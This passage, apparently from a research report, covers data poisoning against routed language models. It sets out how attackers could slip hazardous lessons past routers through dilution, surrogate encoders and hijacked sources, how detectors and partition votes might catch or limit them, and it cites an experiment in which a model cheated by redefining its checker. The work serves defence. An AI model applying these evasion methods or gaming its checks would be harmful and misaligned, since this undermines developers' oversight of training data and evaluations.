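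Paraphrasing might help against text that an attacker has optimised to mislead the encoder. A language model would rewrite each document in plain words, and the router would use the embedding of the paraphrase to choose a mask for the original. A paraphrase of a Spanish lesson surrounded by gibberish would probably keep the lesson and drop the gibberish, so it should land in the hazardous bucket. Paraphrasing doesn't help if the attacker instead hides the lesson in a long, fluent document about something else, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the same proportions and lands in the same benign bucket. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic needed to train a model of the same size on one, so a paraphraser a tenth the size of the main model would add about 3% to the training compute, which is considerable but not prohibitive.

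Another defence is to train on the paraphrases themselves, but it gives only partial protection. When Draganov and colleagues rewrote every poisoned answer with another model, the attack usually weakened but rarely disappeared. In one case, the share of answers that named Ronald Reagan as a favourite fell from 80% to 60%. The paraphrasing model can also introduce its own bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a preference for dolphins from faithful paraphrases by a model that had it, and the preference rose by 18 points even when the text contradicted it. Most of the evidence for this transfer so far comes from teachers and students that share the same underlying model.

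A check that takes less compute is to run a second encoder and flag any document that one encoder places among benign texts and the other places among hazardous ones. Passages optimised for one encoder rarely rank well under another, so this should work against an attacker who has only one of the two. An attacker who has both can optimise against them together, and both encoders will place fluent text on a benign subject among benign texts without any optimisation. The number of false flags depends on how often the encoders disagree about ordinary documents. If they disagree about 1%, a billion documents produce ten million flags.

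The distance between a text and the centre of its bucket takes no extra computation, since the router has already calculated it. In the toy example with Spanish as the hazardous knowledge, an ordinary English story at (0.9, 0.1) is 0.14 from the benign centre, and the story with Spanish dialogue is 0.5 from it. A limit of 0.3 would catch the story with dialogue but miss a document that is one-tenth Spanish, which is 0.25 from the centre.

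An attacker who aims for the centre of a cluster may produce text that is closer to it than ordinary texts are. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, few ordinary texts lie very close to their cluster's average, because each differs from it in its own way. A developer should therefore flag texts that are unusually close to the centre as well as those that are unusually far from it. An attacker who has the encoder can respond by aiming for a typical distance, which is no harder than aiming for the centre.

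### Signs in a model's internal activity

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poison in the numbers that a trained network computes for each example. Activation clustering sorts the examples of each class into groups and looks for an anomalous one. The spectral method assumes that poisoned examples share a feature, such as a trigger, which makes their internal representations line up with one another. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score of example j as

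s_j = (h_j − h̄) · v₁

where h_j is the example's representation, h̄ is the average for its class, and v₁ is the direction in which the representations vary most. The developer flags the examples with the highest scores.

The method works only if the poison determines v₁. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and the poisoned examples lie a distance d from the clean ones along some direction. If both groups have a variance of σ² along that direction, the total variance is

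σ² + ε(1 − ε) · d²

With σ = 1, d = 4 and a tenth of the data poisoned, this variance is 2.44, which may well be the largest in any direction. With 250 poisoned documents in a bucket of 15,000, it is 1.26, and any common difference in topic or style could exceed it. With 250 in a billion, it is 1.000004, so a developer would have to search bucket by bucket. Even then, an attacker could stay hidden by keeping the poison a small share of each bucket.

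The signal in text may not lie along a single direction, because representations of computer code are more diverse than those of pictures, according to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025). Both 2018 methods also need a network already trained on the suspect data, so the developer discovers the poison only after paying for a training run.

Draganov and colleagues tried both methods and two related ones on embeddings from a general-purpose sentence encoder, and their attack still worked against all four. Since a router would use a similar encoder, this suggests that the difference between poisoned and clean answers was too small for a router to detect. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poison, so the outlier detectors had no clean majority to compare it with. In that respect, the test was harder than finding a few poisoned documents in a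 mostly clean bucket.

Poisoned documents that evade the router might be easier to detect using the language model's internals than the router's encoder, because the language model has to process a disguised Spanish passage as Spanish to learn from it. The developer can also compare documents with labelled hazardous texts, so the search doesn't have to rely on finding outliers.

### Signs in the gradient

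Most of the newer detectors examine gradients. Zhao and colleagues compute each example's gradient in the model's last layer, where it forms a large matrix, and measure how evenly its strength spreads over different directions. From the 16 largest singular values, which measure the strength in each direction, they compute shares p_1 to p_16 that add up to 1, and then the normalised entropy

H = −(Σ p_i · log p_i) / log 16

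H is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples had higher values of H. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these examples train the model both to answer the question and to associate the trigger with the link.

Their method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, at poison rates from 1% to 90%. It also found every one when they used knowledge of the defence to design an attack that diluted the poison with ordinary content. On datasets without any poison, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of examples on average, compared with 21% and 27% for two clustering methods. Its rate ranged from 0.06% on two datasets to 10.6% on another, and even the lowest rate would produce 600,000 false flags in a billion documents. The method also relies on finding a conflict between normal behaviour and a trigger, which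 a well-written lesson does not contain.

A more direct approach is to compare each example's gradient with the gradients of texts known to be hazardous. This estimates the dot product that determines how much an example helps the model with a hazardous task. It works very well when the poison is blatant. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a gradient-based method picked out 250 openly harmful examples from among 4,750 clean ones with nearly 100% precision. The approach can also find examples that comparing texts misses. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a training example in which a user disguises a request for hateful text as fiction. Two gradient methods ranked it as the most influential example for many test queries, but a similarity search never retrieved it.

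The results are less encouraging when nothing in the poisoned text resembles the behavior it causes. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a known example, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They took 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones, and measured how closely each program's gradient matched those of the harmful answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

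| Model used to compute gradients | Before training on insecure code | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The signal was strong in only one of the two models, and only after that model had learned the bad behaviour. A developer screening data before training has no such model. The developer could train once, remove the suspicious data and train again, but this would roughly double the compute needed for the main run.

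Hazardous knowledge may be easier to detect. A developer building a router already has labelled examples of the hazardous subject, and a model that has trained on them can supply the comparison gradients. A disguised virology lesson should also be more closely related to an ordinary virology paper than insecure code is to bad advice.

Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using only the last four blocks of a small model and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Eight high-end processors scored 939,343 examples in about an hour. At that rate, a billion examples would take about 8,700 processor hours, more than half of the roughly 15,600 that O'Brien and colleagues needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

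They then removed the fifth of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. An automated attack on the resulting models' safeguards succeeded 37% of the time instead of 48% for one model, and its success rate fell by less for two others. Removing the same amount of data, chosen by a language model that read the text, made almost no difference. Discarding a fifth of the data is crude, though, and discarding two-fifths undid the benefit.

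Influence estimates refine the comparison by taking into account how the loss curves around the model's current parameters. The estimated influence of a text x on the target is

g(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_T

where g_T is the gradient of the target loss and H is now a matrix describing that curvature, which researchers have to approximate. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on lists of numbers that pass on a fondness for an animal. They ranked the lists by estimated influence, trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranking, and compared the top tenth with the bottom.

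Ranking whole lists worked fairly well for a Qwen model, poorly for a Llama model and hardly at all for an OLMo model, except when the animal was a dog. Scoring single tokens was more reliable. The best influence estimate then separated the top and bottom tenths by 25% to 130% of the full dataset's effect. Plain gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues knew which animal to look for and used a model that already had the preference, so a real defender would probably do worse.

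An attacker can make poison harder to detect by diluting it with ordinary text, because a document's gradient is an average over its tokens. If one word in a 200-word English story is Spanish, it has a weight of about 1/200 in that average. Scoring each token separately avoids this dilution, but many harmless rare words will also have unusual gradients.

The developer can also test a document without computing gradients, by measuring the routed model's loss on it with the removable parameters on and then off. If these parameters have specialised in Spanish, they should help to predict a disguised Spanish passage and do little for English. In the earlier toy model, the error on a Spanish phrase was 0.1 with them and 1 without. The test would take two forward passes per document and would not depend on the router's encoder. It would probably fail on the same poison that escapes absorption,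 such as Spanish in an invented spelling. How well it works on real poison is unknown.

### Trial models for each bucket

A developer can also find out what a bucket teaches by training a small model on it and testing that model on the hazardous subject. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times tokens, so trial models with a hundredth of the main model's parameters could cover every bucket once using about 1% of the main run's compute. This tests the combined effect of many documents, including lessons spread across so many documents that no single one looks suspicious.

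Separating the buckets also concentrates the poison, which should make its effect easier to measure. Poison that makes up a few millionths of the corpus might make up 1% of its bucket. But a small trial model may fail to learn what a large model would learn from the same text, and some benign buckets will score high for legitimate reasons, as Italian would if Spanish were the hazardous subject. The test fails if the poison is spread thinly over many buckets, because no trial model is then trained on enough of it.

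Trial models can reveal effects that the developer didn't think to test for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets produced by the same suspect teacher. Each copy's parameters change by some Δ_j. A hidden preference of the teacher should appear in every Δ_j to about the same degree, while the skills the datasets teach should vary. The method therefore looks for the direction

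û ∝ S⁻¹ · Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes differ from one dataset to the next. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays down the directions in which the datasets disagree. In experiments with animal preferences, this recovered the preference without any information about what it was, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no harm to the model's other abilities.

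The method would be poorly suited to comparing buckets, because an evader's lesson is a capability present in some buckets and missing from most, and S⁻¹ suppresses that pattern. Egan and colleagues also warn that the formula returns a direction even when no hidden trait exists, so someone has to interpret the result. To find a hazardous lesson, a developer would do better to look for buckets whose Δ_j differs from the rest and points towards the change that labelled hazardous text produces.

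*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another way to inspect a whole dataset, by searching for a written instruction that would have the same effect on a model as training on the data. If the dataset is number lists generated by a teacher model that loves cats, the instruction should mention cats. The search can also reveal the trait when the dataset includes unrelated material. An instruction can describe a preference in a few words, but it could hardly summarise a body of technical knowledge that the model lacks.

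### Steering vectors as a routing signal

If gradients and internal activity carry information that the text hides, a router could use them directly. In July 2026 an independent experiment tested this with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with some behaviour. A 4-billion-parameter model solved programming puzzles and could cheat by redefining the function that checked its solutions. To get a vector for cheating, the experimenter averaged the difference in internal activity between cheating and honest solutions over about 20 pairs. Training on solutions that pointed along this vector then updated a removable set of weights.

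Routing and ablation reduced cheating on test puzzles from 32% to zero. But a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and a random direction reduced cheating to 9%. To save time, the experimenter had added ready-made cheating solutions from another source to each training batch, without adding honest ones from the same source, so almost any meaningful direction could separate the added solutions from the model's own.

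A second test removed this flaw and measured how well each vector told the model's own cheating solutions from its honest ones. The score combined precision P, the share of flagged solutions that were really cheats, with recall R, the share of cheats that the vector flagged:

F = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

The F0.5 score runs from 0 to 1 and gives precision more weight than recall. It is 0.67 with 80% precision and 40% recall, and 0.44 with 40% precision and 80% recall. Precision deserves the extra weight because absorption can make up for some missed examples, whereas an honest solution flagged by mistake updates only the parameters that the developer will delete.

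| How the vector was made | Internal activity | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| From hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| From pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| From vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| From the true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The experiment also included measurements at two points in the small add-on being trained. Across all four points, no vector made without labels scored above 0.45, and full training runs confirmed that such vectors were too imprecise for routing. The experiment was small, with one model, one way to cheat, and only simple directions.

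Even 0.69 would be far too low for finding rare poison. A detector with 70% precision and 65% recall on an equal mix of cheating and honest solutions wrongly flags about 28% of the honest ones. At that rate, it would flag about 280 million clean documents in a corpus of a billion.

In theory, routing by gradient has a great advantage over routing by content. An attacker can change a text's embedding without changing what the text teaches the model, but a text whose gradient has no component in the hazardous direction teaches nothing hazardous, at least to a first approximation. Changing the gradient to evade the router would therefore also weaken the poison. But in this experiment, gradients were a worse signal than internal activity when the true labels were available. Without labels, the best gradient vector only slightly outperformed the one about vampires. A gradient router would still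 need good labelled examples to define the hazardous direction.

Small effects can also add up. If the router lets through any document whose gradient has a product with the hazardous gradient below a limit t, then D documents just under the limit can together lower the hazardous loss by about D · η · t, where η is the learning rate. The attacker can add more documents, but the developer can lower t only by routing more harmless text to the removable parameters.

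The experimenter also tried relying on absorption instead of a router, starting one of two sets of added weights in the cheating direction. The model cheated on 53% of test puzzles with both sets in place and on 20% after the experimenter ablated that set. When the set started in the opposite direction, the model cheated on 22% after ablation, so the choice of direction may have contributed little to the improvement.

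## Making the router harder to evade

Steering vectors were too imprecise to replace the router's signal, but a developer can instead keep the embedding and change the rule that turns it into a mask. Any such change has some drawback on ordinary text, and the attacker can still respond to it. The developer first has to decide how to handle text that the router can't classify confidently, because several of the other measures work by making the router uncertain about more text.

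### The default for doubtful text

If the router sends doubtful text to the benign stream, a poisoned document only has to fall outside the hazardous buckets to evade it. In the attacks on Apple's NeuralHash, leaving a bucket took a far smaller change than entering a chosen one. If the router sends doubtful text to the hazardous stream, the retained parameters learn nothing from it, but ablation also deletes any harmless knowledge the model learned from it. Sending doubtful text to the unlabelled stream, where absorption can act, is a compromise.

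A developer can create doubt deliberately by requiring a margin. In the toy example with Spanish as the hazardous knowledge, a document's margin was the first number of its embedding minus the second, and English passages had a margin of 0.8. Suppose the router now treats a document as benign only if its margin is at least t. If the hazardous passages have a margin of −m, their share s of the document can be at most

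s ≤ (0.8 − t) / (0.8 + m)

With t at 0.6, the limit falls from 50% to 12.5% for plain Spanish (m = 0.8) and from 80% to 20% for a Spanish lesson explained in English (m = 0.2). Either way, the attacker needs four times as many documents to deliver the same lesson. A million tokens of plain Spanish, in documents of 1,000 tokens, would take 8,000 documents instead of 2,000. The attacker's best response is to dilute the lesson and post more documents, so a margin mainly makes it harder to get enough of them into the training data.

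A stricter default would reserve the benign stream for text the developer has a positive reason to trust and send everything else that isn't clearly hazardous to the unlabelled stream. This would be a fairly small change, because Shilov and colleagues already sent most of their benign text to the unlabelled stream, with a modest loss of general performance. They chose the text for the benign stream at random. If a developer vetted that text instead, poison would reach the benign stream only if the vetting failed. If the vetting worked, a million-token lesson would have the effect of about 6,700 tokens instead of 106,000, by the earlier estimate.

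How much useful ability the model loses depends on how narrow the vetted text is. If that text included no poetry or computer code, the model might come to rely on its removable parameters for them. Nobody has measured this loss. An attacker could respond by getting poisoned text into the vetted collection, or by making it so unlike the labelled hazardous text that absorption fails.

### Keeping the encoder secret

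Keeping the router's encoder secret makes placement harder because text optimised for one encoder rarely works on another. Li and colleagues found this in a 2026 comparison of eight encoders, and it held even for Contriever, the easiest of them to attack directly.

That result applies to an attacker who reuses text made for another encoder. A more patient attacker would first train a surrogate, a model that imitates the secret encoder's outputs, and optimise the text against it. Li and colleagues did not test this attack because good surrogates of large encoders take a lot of resources to train, and a poor one would have made the encoders look safer than they are. They call the attack an important open threat.

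An attacker needs outputs from the secret encoder to train a surrogate, so the developer has to guard those outputs as carefully as the encoder itself. A secret random hash has the same weakness, since the adversary that Kapralov and colleagues designed needs only the answers to its queries. They mention adding noise to the answers, a possible remedy from work on other algorithms, so that the answers reveal little about the random choices behind them. Adding noise might suit an internal tool that shows staff how a text would be routed.

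Stored embeddings are sensitive too. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that embeddings can be translated from one model's space into another's without access to the encoder or any text embedded by both. Someone who stole a developer's embeddings could perhaps translate them into the space of a public encoder and see roughly where the benign buckets lie. It is unknown whether the translation would be accurate enough to aim a document at a bucket.

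Keeping the encoder secret helps most if the developer chooses or trains it after collecting the corpus, when attackers can no longer adjust the poison. A private version of a public encoder gives less protection than one trained separately, because attacks sometimes transfer between related models. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks transferred more strongly when the attacker had a narrow target, as an attacker aiming for a single bucket would.

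An evader's best response to a secret router is to write ordinary prose. Li and Lupart tested their fluent imitations of real documents on four ranking systems that had not been used to make them. On most datasets, the imitations fooled these systems more often than the garbled text produced by the older token-replacement method. A crude control, real documents with 30% of their tokens replaced at random, did better still, probably because the other 70% was unchanged. An evader could put a lesson in the replaced part, but hazardous words would all pull the embedding in one direction, which random words don't.

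The developer can also change the encoder, or redraw a random hash, during training. Suppose the developer uses ten encoders in turn, and an attacker has a copy of one. All the attacker's documents pass that encoder and 1% pass each of the others. If the model reads each document once, the share that passes is

(1 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 ≈ 11%

so the attacker needs about nine times as many documents.

Rotation could backfire if training makes several passes over the corpus. Suppose each router misses a random tenth of the poisoned documents. Over seven passes, a fixed router would miss the same tenth every time, while a changing one would miss 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of them at least once. The retained parameters would receive the same number of poisoned updates but from about five times as many documents, so what they learn might generalize more broadly. Ordinary hazardous texts near a router's decision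 boundary would also switch sides between passes, and some of them would update the retained parameters each time.

### Requiring several encoders to agree

Using several encoders together offers more protection than using them one at a time. Under an agreement rule, a text counts as benign only if every encoder places it in a benign bucket. An attacker with a copy of one encoder would then get at most 1% of the poison past a second one.

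The benefit depends on whether the encoders make different mistakes. Suppose a share c of the poisoned documents looks benign to any encoder because the lesson is thinly spread through innocent prose, and each of the remaining documents passes any one encoder with an independent probability q. With n encoders, the share that passes is

c + (1 − c) · qⁿ

If c is 20% and q is 10%, one encoder passes 28% of the documents, two pass 20.8% and three pass 20.1%. A second encoder removes most of the optimised text, but adding more encoders can't bring the share that passes below c. The encoders should come from different families, since related ones are more likely to make the same mistakes.

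Requiring agreement among three encoders with 100 million parameters each would add only about 1% to the compute needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. If each encoder wrongly flags a different 1% of benign texts, about 3% of benign text moves to the unlabelled stream.

An attacker who knows all the encoders can optimise a text against them together. Li and colleagues tested only passages built against one encoder at a time, so it is an open question how much harder a joint attack would be for text. The nearest evidence comes from PADHASH, the poisoning attack on image hash functions, which sometimes worked even on an architecture outside the group used to prepare it. Adding a secret encoder to a known group might therefore not stop every attack.

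### Sturdier boundaries and sturdier encoders

Someone who can influence the router's training data can move its cluster boundaries instead of disguising the text. A developer can prevent this by fitting the clusters to trusted data and then freezing them. Current designs don't do this. For example, Ghosal and colleagues fitted their clusters to the same web text they trained their model on.

Trusted data helps little with a typical cluster in a large corpus, because 250 poisoned documents would barely move its centre. But if they were added to a cluster of 500 documents on an obscure subject, they would move the centre a third of the way to the poison (250/750). Trusted data also matters when the developer decides which buckets are benign, since a few planted documents could make a small bucket look harmless to someone who samples it.

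A trusted collection will lack some subjects and styles, and text unlike anything in it fits no cluster well and must go to the unlabelled stream. If the collection is public, an attacker with the right encoder can also reproduce the clusters and write text that falls on the desired side of the frozen boundaries. The developer should therefore keep the selection secret.

Adversarial training is meant to improve the encoder itself by showing it examples of attacks along with the right answers. Li and Lupart made one deceptive document for each of 7,000 search queries and trained the SimLM encoder to rank them low. This reduced their attack's success rate by only a relative 7.9% on average, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. The encoder's ordinary search results were as good as before. The experiment was preliminary, and an attacker could optimise again against the new encoder.

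Choosing a different encoder currently makes a bigger difference. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the attack's success rate on one collection fell from 25.1% with the smallest Qwen3 encoder (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% with the largest (8 billion). But running the largest over a whole corpus would add about a fifth to the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model. The attack never succeeded against the GTE encoder, and nobody outside its developer can explain why, because its training details are not public.

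Attempts to reproduce such robustness have not worked so far. On one collection, encoders whose embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions were easier to poison. Li and colleagues trained a small encoder to spread its embeddings out, which reduced the average cosine between texts from 0.80 to 0.14 but did not make the encoder more robust to misspelled or reworded queries. A standard measure of how strongly a network can amplify small changes did not predict robustness either.

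Smoothing changes the encoder's input but not the encoder itself. The router embeds many random fragments of a text and uses the bucket that most of them fall in. If each fragment keeps a random 5% of a document's tokens and an attacker has added ten optimised tokens, 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the fragments contain none of them, so the addition doesn't change the majority vote. With 100 added tokens, only 0.6% of the fragments contain none. Smoothing should therefore stop the ten-token prefixes that Chang and colleagues used to hijack AI systems, but not the 100-token additions in Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack. Embedding a hundred fragments of this size would take about five times as much computation as embedding the text once, and scattered words may give the encoder too little information.

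In image recognition, smoothing can provably prevent any change below a certain size from altering the result. This guarantee means little for routing, because a poisoned document has no original to measure the change from. An attacker can also spread a lesson evenly through a document, so that it makes up the same small proportion of each fragment as of the whole.

### Routing by verified source

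If a router sorts texts only by publisher, an attacker cannot evade it by changing a text's wording. The developer would let text from trusted publishers update the retained parameters and send all other text to the unlabelled stream. Roland and colleagues came close to this when they labelled whole datasets by origin.

The main drawback of routing by source is that sources don't divide neatly by subject. A reputable medical journal publishes some hazardous virology, and most of the web's harmless text comes from publishers that nobody has checked. A developer who trusted only checked publishers would have a small benign stream, and would still let hazardous articles through if they trusted everything those publishers printed. It makes sense to treat a text as benign only if its source is trusted and its content looks harmless.

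A verified publisher's site can also contain text by unverified authors. Graf and colleagues' attack used comments, which appear on legitimate websites under the site's own address. A source router would have to remove such text or treat each commenter as a separate, unknown source. An attacker could also break into a trusted site or buy an abandoned one.

If new sources are trusted by default, the attacker can create them in bulk. Repeating a lesson under many names also helps the attacker against NULLs, which choose a set of removable neurons for each source from its name alone. When the developer switches off one source's neurons, facts that it shares with other sources survive. That is appropriate for a publisher's takedown request, but a lesson posted under 250 names would probably also end up in the shared neurons rather than the removable ones.

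Cleaning up afterwards would be difficult as well. Each article in Ghosal and colleagues' Wikipedia model uses 100 of the 8,000 removable neurons in a layer. If the developer found all 250 poisoned sources and permanently deleted their neurons, the share of removable neurons left would be

(1 − 100/8000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 4%

and most of what the model knew from individual articles would go too. The developer could instead stop using those 250 sets and leave the weights in place, but this works only if nobody else can run the model with them switched on. Ghosal and colleagues did not test an attacker who creates or takes over sources.

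### Splitting the data and taking a vote

All these measures are meant to keep poison out of the benign buckets. Certified partition defences instead limit the effect that a given number of poisoned documents can have once they get in. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard version for image classifiers.

1. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. It has nothing to do with meaning. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
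2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. For each question, all k models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 60 vote for answer A, 30 for answer B and ten for other answers. An inserted example joins exactly one part, so it can change only one model. In the worst case, it switches that model's vote from A to B. After r insertions,

votes for A ≥ 60 − r

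votes for B ≤ 30 + r

and A is certain to win if 60 − r > 30 + r, which means r < 15. With 14 insertions, A still leads by at least 46 to 44. With 15, the vote could be tied at 45, and A would win only if the rule for breaking ties favoured it. In general, a lead of L votes withstands just under L/2 insertions, or exactly L/2 if ties go the right way. Since L cannot exceed k, no answer has a guarantee above k/2. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another.

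The guarantee doesn't depend on where the attacker places the poison. If all 14 examples land in one part, they can change only one vote. The attacker does the most damage by putting one in each of 14 parts that voted for A, and the calculation already assumes this. The hash function can therefore be public, but it must assign each example to a part based on that example alone. This rules out assigning examples by clusters fitted to the poisoned corpus, because poison could then move other examples between parts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data.

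Accuracy falls because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that left the answer correct for at least half of the test pictures.

| Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
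| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. Photographs are harder, and dividing them into smaller sets weakened the guarantee because the models' predictions no longer agreed.

#### Why a shared core breaks the guarantee

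The proof requires that each poisoned example affect only one voter. In a routed model, every benign document updates the same retained parameters, so one poisoned document can in principle affect every answer. The model therefore has only one voter, and the proof guarantees no protection in that case. Giving each bucket its own block of parameters doesn't help if all the blocks build on a common core.

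In Levine and Feizi's second method, all the models use the same image features, learned from the whole training set without labels, and only the labels are split into parts. With 1,000 parts, the vote on photographs was 89% accurate and was guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels for at least half of the test pictures. But this guarantee holds only if the training pictures themselves are trustworthy, because a poisoned picture could corrupt the shared features and affect every model's vote.

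The same limit applies to language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of one 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change which tool the copies selected by vote. This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because all 500 copies inherited whatever the original model had learned in pretraining, including any poison.

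Voting on longer text is harder because each token depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 models on data about which answers people prefer. With the basic vote, the text that one poisoned example could not alter averaged about six tokens. With nine poisoned examples, it averaged at most half a token. Running the 500 tool-use models one after another on a single processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Training only the last three layers of each model made answering about six times faster, but reduced the median guarantee to 163 and accuracy from 67% to 54%.

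#### Against a few hundred documents

An answer would need the unanimous support of at least 500 models to withstand the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. If the models split 60% to 30%, the developer would need about 1,670 of them. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Split into 500 parts, that data would give each model about 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, the size that Roland and colleagues used for children's stories. A vote among 500 such models could not replace the large one. The developer would need 20,000 parts to withstand the 10,000 documents that might teach a body of knowledge.

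Better versions exist, but none would close this gap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models to get larger guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a few robust models can outperform a very fine partition, though only against changed labels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, partition defences are already within a constant factor of the best possible, and tasks that take a lot of data, such as learning a language, are inherently hard to protect.

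The guarantee is also weakest on hazardous questions, where a developer worried about evasion needs it most. A lead of hundreds of votes requires models that agree, but models without any hazardous knowledge will give scattered wrong answers to these questions. Suppose the most common wrong answer has six votes, the correct one has three and no other has more than four. Two poisoned documents that each switch a vote from the leading answer to the correct one would make the correct answer win. For the vote to protect against this, the models would have to agree on something else, such as declining to answer.

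In practice, voting probably does better than the guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can provably withstand, to make the models mention a chosen company or topic. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, but voting reduced this to 5.7%. One likely reason is that each model is trained on only a twentieth of the poison. If poisoning one model takes about 250 documents, switching the 16 votes needed to overturn a lead of 60 to 30 would take 4,000 documents instead of 16. If the attacker also doesn't know the hash function and has to spread the poison over all 100 parts, it would take about 25,000.

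The guarantee is much easier to get for the router than for the language model. The router's task is closer to image classification, so it could be a vote among small classifiers, each trained on its own part of the labelled data. For any text on which the classifiers largely agreed, a few dozen poisoned labels or documents provably could not change the routing. This would block attacks on the router's training data like PADHASH, for which 65 pictures were enough. It would not stop an attacker who writes a text that most of the classifiers misjudge even without poisoned training data.

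The table sets the measures against the four conditions for evasion. A dash means little or no direct effect.

| Measure | Entry | Placement | Teaching | Survival | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, with doubtful text in the unlabelled stream | More documents needed | Benign stream harder to reach | Smaller share of lesson per document | Absorption can act on more poison | Dilute the lesson and post more |
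| Benign stream of vetted text only | Poison must pass vetting | Looking harmless no longer enough | – | Absorption can act on almost all poison | Write a lesson unlike the labelled text |
| Secret encoder | – | Stops most optimised text | – | – | Write ordinary prose on a benign subject |
| Changing encoder | More documents needed | Smaller share passes | – | May blur specialisation | Post more |
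| Agreement between encoders | – | Text must pass every encoder | – | Absorption can act on rejected poison | Dilute the lesson in innocent prose |
| Clusters from trusted data | – | Boundaries stay put | – | – | Write for the fixed boundaries |
| Adversarial training | – | Slightly harder | – | – | Optimise against the new encoder |
| Smoothing | – | Stops short optimised additions | – | – | Add more text or spread the lesson evenly |
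| Verified sources | Poison needs a trusted source | Wording no longer matters | – | – | Take over or create sources |
| Partition and vote | More documents needed | Makes no difference | Each model sees less poison | A few captured models cannot outvote the rest | Target questions on which clean models disagree |

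## How to test a routed model against an attacker who adapts

Every defence in the table above has an attack that works best against it, and nobody has tried most of those attacks on a routed model. Until someone does, a developer can't tell whether a router resists attack or has only been tested on poison designed for something else.

### Poison built to get past a defence

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave an early demonstration of attacks adapted to a defence. They tested five common detectors used for data sanitisation, which removes anomalous examples before training. These included detectors that looked for examples far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or poorly fitted by a trained model. None of the existing attacks they tested got past these detectors, but three new attacks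 they designed did. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The new attacks treat the defence as a constraint. The attacker looks for examples that do the most damage among those the detector will accept. Against a routed model, the same problem would read

maximise the ablated model's skill at the hazardous task

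subject to b(x) being benign for every poisoned document x

where b(x) is the bucket of x.

Koh and colleagues also found that a detector that looks for isolated points accepts a small, tight group of poisoned examples, because each has the others as neighbours. A developer who tests a detector on one poisoned document at a time would miss this. The experiments used simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data and only wanted to cause errors. The same method of testing applies to routing, but the figures don't, because teaching a language model a subject is a harder goal.

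A defence can also fail after its detector has worked correctly. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) proposed a repair for backdoored image classifiers. For each picture, the repair compares the network's internal features with those of clean pictures. If the picture's features look unusual, the repair replaces them with the average features of clean pictures from outside the attacker's target class. Across four kinds of trigger, this cut the attack's average success rate from 99.5% to 7.1%.

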